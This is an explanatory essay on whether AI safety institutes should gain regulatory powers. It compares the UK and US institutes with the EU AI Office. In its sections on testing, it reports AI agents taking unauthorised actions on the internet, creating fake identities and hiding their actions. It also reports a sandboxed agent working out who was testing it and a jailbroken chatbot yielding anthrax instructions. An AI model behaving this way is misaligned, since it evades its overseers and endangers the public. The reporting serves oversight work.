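# Should AI safety institutes regulate, or stay technical bodies without regulatory powers?

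## What is an AI safety institute, and what would make it a regulator?

AI safety institutes are government bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI models and research their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Neither can compel a company to do anything. The European Union placed similar testing work in the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission that can also fine model providers or restrict the sale of their models. The open question is whether institutes like the British and American ones should acquire similar powers, or whether they do their technical work better without them.

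Both of the older bodies have changed their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for most of 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The labels "the UK institute" and "the US institute" are less likely to go out of date.

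### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, knew far more about them than any government did. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported that only a few private organisations ran evaluations of the most advanced systems, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The leading companies did most of this work internally, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. ChatGPT's release had already surprised ministers. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called it a "Sputnik moment" in the paper's foreword, and the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from future advances.

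Ministers gave two reasons for having a government body run tests that a university or charity could also run. They argued that evaluations touching on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold, and that a government could not write good rules for a technology it did not understand. On the second argument, the institute was a step towards regulation, since the government would first find out what the models do and then decide what to require of their makers. Ministers left open which body would impose those requirements.

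Ministers said the institute was "not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe, its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests, and it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The leading companies had promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team from which the institute grew, priority access to their models, but ministers wrote only that they would seek the same for the institute. Three years later, the institute still has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

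Other governments took up the idea quickly. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, and by that October *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a similar body. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with three features in common. First, each was a technical government institution built around specialists. The UK institute had hired Geoffrey Irving and the US institute Paul Christiano, both influential researchers on AI safety. Second, each worked only on the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. Third, none had regulatory powers.

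Araujo and colleagues thought the missing powers were an advantage. They argued that a body with heavier responsibilities needs heavier procedures to keep it fair and transparent, and that these institutes had benefited from being small and quick. Staying out of regulation had also kept the institutes clear of political fights over a valuable industry. The three authors judged that an institute would probably do better to stay out in most jurisdictions. This was their opinion about bodies less than a year old, so it deserves limited weight. All three institutes in the sample also took shape under the influence of one British process, which led up to the November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, so their common features may show only that governments borrowed from each other. The institutes also did different work. The Japanese institute announced that it would carry out no research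 and development of its own and planned to draw on evaluations by its counterparts abroad.

### From research to fines

"No regulatory powers" can describe many different arrangements. A public body can affect a developer's business in at least eight ways, ranging from advice the company is free to ignore to demands that carry consequences if it doesn't comply.

The mildest is research. The UK institute built Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and released it as open source. Advice comes next. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, the same institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read the conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day, including the institute's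 caveat that it remained "highly uncertain". The letter carried weight because it went to the Prime Minister, but it didn't oblige anyone to act.

Writing standards is a step up from giving advice, because standards set out how a whole industry should do something. One example is the US institute's draft of best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. In February, NIST (2026) described the draft as recently out for public comment. The next step up is testing models with the developer's consent. For example, Anthropic let the UK institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the US institute received the results too.

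Compulsory access means that a developer must hand over information or open its model to testing, whether or not it consents. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, providers of general-purpose models must give the EU AI Office technical documentation on request. Binding requirements govern how the developer runs its business. The same Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. An order to stop a release applies to the model itself, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU. The last power is to impose fines, which the Commission can do when a provider breaches its duties under the Act.

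| Step | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, advice, writing standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing by consent | Yes | Yes | Need not rely on consent |
| Compulsory access | No | No | Yes |
| Binding requirements | No | No | Yes, those of the AI Act |
| Orders to stop a release | No | No | Yes |
| Fines | No | No | Yes |

In law the European powers belong to the Commission, which exercises them through the Office.

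If a regulator is a public body with legal powers to make developers meet requirements, an institute becomes one when it gains those powers. Compulsory access to models is not enough, because an institute with only that power could examine every frontier model on the market and still have to persuade developers to fix whatever it found. A legislature can grant access without granting the other powers, and British MPs have begun to treat them separately. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop as two of ten gaps in British law. The committee does not want the UK institute to fill them all. It recommends a new regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit deployment, according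 to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Writing standards and testing by consent are harder to place than the other steps, because their force depends on what happens if a developer declines. A developer can ignore the US institute's draft practices without penalty. The EU's codes of practice are also voluntary and may contain much the same technical advice, but Araujo and colleagues explain that a company which does not follow them must prove its compliance with the Act by other, more burdensome means.

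It can likewise be unclear whether a company's consent is voluntary. The US government asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before releasing them, under an order described in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The accompanying testing framework is voluntary, and the White House had still not published it in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But the same administration had put export controls on a leading AI company earlier that year. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on the subject, has indicated that it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, raises the possibility that this is jawboning, meaning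 pressure on companies to agree to things that no law requires.

That reading comes from a critic of government power, and one official's remark does not prove that any particular company shared a model out of fear. It does show that companies may agree to the requests of an institute without powers because other parts of government have them. Araujo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the institutes' place in government had probably helped them negotiate access, since companies that refused risked stronger measures. A record of voluntary cooperation is therefore weaker evidence for the no-powers design than it first appears, because some of the cooperation may be due to powers held elsewhere in the same government.

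### One network for both kinds

The EU AI Office belongs to the same international network as the institutes without regulatory powers. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and chose members for the work they did, with little regard to their legal form. Shortly before the first meeting, Araujo and colleagues expected the Office to represent the EU because it already acted as an institute internationally. The Office had an AI safety unit, treated evaluations as a core activity and had opened a technical dialogue with the US institute.

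In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network completed its first joint guidance that month, covering how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities in a test. Regulators and research bodies can both agree to this guidance because it doesn't commit them to act on a bad result.

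### Statutory footing, independence and enforcement power

Calls to strengthen an institute can mean giving it a statutory footing, independence or enforcement power. An institute has a statutory footing when legislation establishes it and sets its duties, so a minister alone cannot abolish it. It is independent when ministers cannot dictate its findings, decide what it publishes or remove its head for an unwelcome result. It has enforcement power when it can order changes, stop a release or impose a penalty.

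Existing bodies have each of these without the other two. NIST, the US institute's parent agency, exists under an act of Congress, but it answers to the Secretary of Commerce and cannot make companies follow its standards. The Commons committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth* is independent of ministers and examines their work; its powers come from the standing orders of the House, with no statute behind them, and it cannot order a developer to withhold a model. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, yet the Commission created the Office by its own decision and keeps it within its own staff. (The powers themselves do come from legislation, as any power to fine must.)

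If Parliament passed a short act naming the UK institute and listing its duties, the institute would be harder to close. But Anthropic or OpenAI could still refuse to give it a model, and ministers could still decide how much of its advice the public saw. In 2023 the UK government promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which meant independence from companies, not ministers, and it set the institute up inside a government department. The warning of November 2026 became public because the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If a prime minister did not want a warning published, an institute without independence in law would have little legal basis for publishing it anyway.

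Giving the US institute the power to fine developers would not change whom its staff report to. The Associated Press describes the institute as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the same article cites two anonymous former officials who say its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the article fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the President could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

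## What do the UK and US institutes do without regulatory powers?

Most testing at the UK and US institutes is voluntary for the developer, which also chooses which version of the model to send and decides afterwards what to fix. The institutes control the testing itself. They can also share what they learn with the rest of government, and much of the UK institute's influence comes from doing so.

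### One test from start to finish

The institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements, in which developers give them access though no law requires it. The American agreements cover evaluation before a model's public release, assessment afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Eastern Eye reports that the UK institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others, before wider deployment.

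An institute depends on the developer's consent for each new model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the UK institute would not get the companies' latest systems. A developer can also choose which governments get access. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The Indian Express reports that the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

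Next the company supplies a model, and the version it supplies determines what the test can measure. A finished model is usually trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters may block answers it would otherwise give. Testing with these safeguards in place shows what a determined attacker could get out of the product, while testing without them shows what the underlying model can do. When a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is unable to plan one or has only been trained to refuse.

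NIST says that developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a company keeps a model's internal parameters private, only that company can supply such a version. Researchers at the UK institute do not receive details of how developers train and build the leading models, so they have to infer what a company's own engineers can look up. They also work to the company's timetable, since no law makes a launch wait for their results.

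Consent matters least during testing, because the institute chooses its own questions and methods. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express describes a session at the UK institute in which four specialists tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, but eventually gave detailed instructions after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. This is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The same team, led by computer scientist Xander Davies, took about six hours to get hacking tips from the then-newest version of ChatGPT.

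In the United States, evaluators from other parts of government may join the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the institute convenes on AI and national security, with experts from several agencies. The American agreements also support testing in classified settings, which presumably lets evaluators use questions they could not show to a company.

After a test, the UK team sends its findings to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies said. In the US, NIST says its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". The company is free to retrain the model, add a filter, limit who may use it, postpone the launch or do nothing. The institutes also need the company's consent to check a repair before launch, because the company has to give them the repaired model.

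The UK institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has reason to be careful, since a full account of how to break a safeguard would help anyone who wants to break it. The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot in the anthrax test, so customers can't tell whose product failed.

Other findings come out in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and a related model, Fable, list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute. Neither card lists any from the US institute. Companies write their own cards, so they have considerable say over how much of an institute's work readers see there. The US institute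 published its own assessments until the administration stopped it in June 2026.

### What the UK institute found in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tested frontier models for two years before publishing its first analysis of trends in them, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's work focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

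One of its cyber tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A skilled human hacker would usually need 20 hours to complete it. In the spring of 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster.

The length of the sequence makes the test demanding. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot retry will complete all 32 steps in about one in five attempts (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it will finish nearly three in four. Real systems can retry, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes the whole sequence.

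The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, and on multi-step attack simulations. It found continued improvement on the challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulations. From the challenges alone, testers might have concluded that Mythos was only continuing an existing trend. The institute published the results on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The results don't show how well Mythos would do against a real company's network, with staff watching for intruders.

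The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that successive generations of models can complete on their own. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the institute put the doubling time at under five months, and it says the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. Doubling every five months multiplies task length by more than five in a year, compared with almost three at the eight-month rate.

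The AI Security Institute can run some evaluations without any company's permission. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can test the models. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap suggests how soon a dangerous capability in a closed model may be available to download, which helps a government decide how to treat that capability. But to measure the gap, the institute also needs results for closed models, and before release it can get those only from the companies.

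Test results are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it might then behave better than it would in ordinary use. The UK institute studies whether models do this. In April 2026 it described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks by operating software. The researchers placed the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model doesn't know who is testing it, although the experiment doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour because of what it had learned.

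In the institute's own tests from 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents took 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised, across 10 of the 122 runs. Eastern Eye reports in general terms that AI systems in the institute's recent tests attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions, all without being told to.

An organisation that only read companies' safety reports would avoid this risk, but it would have to take the companies' word for what their agents do. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic have also been involved in security incidents during testing. If the institute became a regulator, it might have to penalise a company for a failure much like its own, which would be awkward. But staff who have watched agents exceed their instructions are probably better placed to judge whether a company's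 precautions are adequate.

### The US institute's agreements and standards

In May 2026 the US institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. No statute had fixed the original terms, so the administration could seek new ones from the companies without going to Congress.

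By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. It may have tested fewer than 40 models before their release, because the agreements also cover assessment after release and other research. The total also doesn't show how many evaluations found a serious problem, or how many led a developer to change anything.

The American agreements also serve a wider purpose than safety. According to NIST, they are supposed to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of the state of international competition. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute:

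- spreading the adoption of AI through the American economy
- shaping international conditions in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The first two are closer to trade promotion, while the last two overlap with the UK institute's security work. If Congress gave the US institute enforcement powers and left this list unchanged, the same staff would have to both promote companies and enforce rules against them.

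NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the renamed US institute, describes the institute as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. "Super intelligence" in the name is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The institute's standards work has continued under that name. Besides its earlier draft on benchmark testing, it has produced key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, as NIST announced. The practices are voluntary, but they could still have some effect, since they give smaller developers a procedure they would otherwise have to write themselves. A legislature or government purchasing department could also make the practices compulsory later, without drafting technical rules from scratch.

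The US institute has little formal authority within government. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to it, and in 2026 other officials made the main decisions about restricting particular models.

### Staff and money

The UK institute's budget can appear six, eight or almost fifty times as large as the American one's, depending on which published figures are used. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives the ratio as about eight to one. The ratios differ because some figures cover a single year, others cover several, and the largest includes spending outside the institute.

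| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| £360 million (about $480 million) | Government money behind the UK institute, with no period given | The Indian Express |
| £120 million | Additional investment in the UK institute, announced in October 2026, with no period given | AFP |
| £500 million | Budget money for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils | 10 Downing Street |
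| $10 million | One year's allocation to the US institute | Associated Press |
| About $15 million | The US institute's funding for 2026, including part of a loan | Transformer |

The annual estimates of the UK institute's budget agree fairly well. One is eight times the US institute's $10 million, or about $80 million. Transformer puts the US budget at $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and the UK budget at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. At either rate, the £360 million would last five or six years, so it is almost certainly a multi-year total. The ratio of almost fifty to one is misleading because it compares that total with a single year of US funding.

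The £500 million also pays for defending public services, so it is not the institute's budget either. American lawmakers have discussed narrowing the funding gap. One bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the US institute's funding to $20 million.

The UK institute describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. The Indian Express reported that it had about 100 staff in spring 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Transformer says the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as its US counterpart, which suggests the US institute has about 30 people if both publications count staff the same way. British staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many of the institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions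 at AI companies, and recruitment remains difficult.

The US institute has strong specialists, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. But it has lost staff and has no permanent director. According to the Associated Press, the head of NIST was its acting director in November 2026.

Neither institute has legal powers, so such powers cannot explain why the companies' system cards include the UK institute's findings but not the US institute's. Money, staff and political support are more likely explanations. Secrecy may account for some of the difference, because the US institute can test in classified settings and its results may reach companies without being published. Even so, the comparison suggests that a government can get considerably more out of an institute without giving it new powers, by funding more staff and listening to them.

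### Advising government

The UK institute has several routes into government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, held a second post as AI adviser to Keir Starmer, who was prime minister until July 2026. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute's findings will inform the existing regulators that oversee AI. A test result could lead to binding action through those regulators, but only where they already have authority over the matter.

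The UK's AI Security Institute acted most directly through a letter its directors wrote to warn Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. According to a summary of its evidence in Inc. Russia, a business publication, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The summary also reported that the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents to do almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

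The directors worried that this automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds another. This process might compress years of technical change into a much shorter time. They told Burnham that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reports.

The directors also argued that the process could be dangerous without becoming fully automatic. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. The directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

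Part of the letter concerns how the institute tests models. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and some models may never go on sale. Tests arranged around a public launch therefore come late or may never happen, and governments may learn what the most advanced systems can do long after the companies do.

The letter also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results without human help. Much of the evidence came from the developers' self-assessments. This weakens the institute's advice. The institute can check a model's abilities when it has the model, but it has no legal means of checking how much of a company's research that model performs.

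When Burnham read out the conclusion to MPs on 30 November, he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Two of the principles he proposed for it, according to 10 Downing Street, were that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI developers.

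The letter was probably not the only cause. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and an attack that he said AI tools had enabled had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. He had also been talking to the institute for several days, so its influence began before the letter. The institute gave him a technical judgement from inside government, which he could quote to MPs without relying on a company's account of its own products.

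None of the announcements placed a new legal duty on AI developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which contains tougher fines, but its duties to protect against attacks fall on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards for developers within weeks, covering monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research and risk management.

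## How does the EU AI Office join technical evaluation to enforcement?

The EU AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for both technical evaluation and enforcement. Its AI Office can require a developer to open a model for testing, and the Commission can then act on the results. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission was known to have used only the mildest of them, a formal request for information.

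### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act calls a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU a provider. Every provider must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, as the news site Arab48 explains. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act treats those models as posing a "systemic risk".

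SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk, which has three conditions. The risk must be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

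That definition alone would be hard to apply, so the Act as adopted in 2024 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category despite passing this threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. Training computation is only a rough indicator of danger, but a company can estimate it before there is a finished model to test.

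According to European Commission guidance, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The system therefore depends on companies reporting honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which advocacy groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

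A provider in this category must evaluate its model, including by having testers attack it. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Publishing the model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the dangers providers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, AI systems escaping human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and harm to fundamental rights.

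Much of that list overlaps with the UK institute's research. But in the EU the provider must do the testing, and the Office mainly checks whether the provider did it properly. The Act does not generally require approval before launch, so a company can put a model on sale without waiting for the Office to examine it.

### Information, access and orders

Article 91 of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, allows the Commission to request the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

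Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to check a provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so a compliance evaluation will normally follow a request for information. It may also investigate systemic risks in one of the most capable models without first making such a request, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts.

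The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what testers can demand. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The UK institute tests whichever version of a model the developer agrees to send, whereas in the EU the Commission specifies which components it must have access to, by what technical means and by what deadline. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. That wording probably allows the Commission to ask for a version without safety filters, although the regulation doesn't mention filters.

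Two smaller provisions deal with ways a provider could frustrate a test. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, which matters when an attack needs thousands of prompts, as the UK team's anthrax test did. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, because a provider that could read the logs would know the questions and could train its next model to pass.

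The link from evaluation to enforcement is in Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which apply to providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models pose a systemic risk
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

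The first item leaves out Article 55, which sets the extra duties for the most capable models. So, on the wording here, the Commission seems to need a worrying evaluation before it can request a particular safety fix, such as a stronger filter. Withdrawal and recall carry no such condition. It is odd that the milder remedy has the stricter test, though a court would probably still want strong evidence before upholding a recall. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to carry one out.

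The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it uses any of these powers. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, which spares the provider a contested case. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information when it closed the case, or if the model's risks change significantly.

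Under the same regulation, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. It can do so only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach (a prima facie finding of infringement). This is the closest the Commission comes to being able to stop a launch at short notice.

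It may also be the power most open to challenge. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and the provisions the Commission based the regulation on refer to "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards". If the Commission blocked a company's launch, the company could argue that a regulation of this kind cannot create a new power.

### Fines, and how a provider can contest them

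Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules for these models. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

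| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Largest possible fine | Fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The percentage applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, so a large technology company can't lower its maximum fine by placing its models in a small subsidiary. A loss-making developer can be fined too, because the calculation ignores profit.

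These are maximum fines, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. For a large company, losing the European market could cost far more than the fine. If the company in the last row made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing those sales for a year would cost it €2 billion in revenue, more than six times the maximum fine.

The Office's specialists can conclude that a model is dangerous and prepare the case, but the Commission, led by politically appointed commissioners, makes the formal decision to restrict the model or fine its provider. Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, every reference to the Office in the Act is treated as a reference to the Commission.

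Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider may also see the documents behind the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. As a rule, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company may read the unredacted file, a restriction that protects competitors who have given evidence.

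A provider that still objects can go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, and that would include a demand for access to a model. Going to court does not automatically suspend a decision. The provider has to ask the judges to suspend it, and must comply in the meantime or risk a fine.

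Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024 that heavier responsibilities bring heavier procedures, and these rules support that argument. The Commission could not impose a fine as quickly as the UK institute published its findings on Mythos, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Publication imposed no penalty, so the institute did not need to hold a hearing first.

### How technical knowledge reaches the Commission

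The Commission set up the Office in May 2024 with five units and plans for more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. One unit covered AI safety, which included evaluating the most capable models. The others covered regulation and compliance, research in AI and robotics, innovation policy, and uses of AI for the public good.

The total is therefore a poor guide to how many people could test a model. An even split would have given the safety unit 28 people, although the Commission never promised to divide staff evenly. The UK institute had about 100 staff in spring 2026, and its main work is technical research. The Office probably has more staff than the UK institute but a smaller share of technical staff, and probably fewer model testers overall. The gap may have narrowed since, as the Commission was adding staff when enforcement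 began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The Office makes up some of the difference with outside experts. Its scientific panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Panel members must be independent of every AI provider, and Commission rules provide for paying them for tasks the Office assigns. Because these tasks are occasional, the panel adds less capacity than 60 extra employees would.

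The panel can also send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. Such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. Separately, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its own work, if it substantiates the request. The Commission does not have to agree in either case. But the panel gives experts outside the Commission a formal way to raise a concern, and the UK institute has no counterpart to it in law.

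The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it has to consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with AI providers, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence. These checks matter because the field is small, and companies hire many of the same specialists to test their models.

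The Office is developing a system to score the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators that companies use, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a good evaluator should have expertise in the risk concerned and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. If the Office can trust these evaluators' tests, it has less need to repeat them with its own limited staff.

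Enforcement also draws on technical knowledge through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act states the duty to assess and mitigate risks in broad terms, and the Code turns it into procedures that a company can follow and the Office can inspect.

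Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

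### What the Commission has done since August 2026

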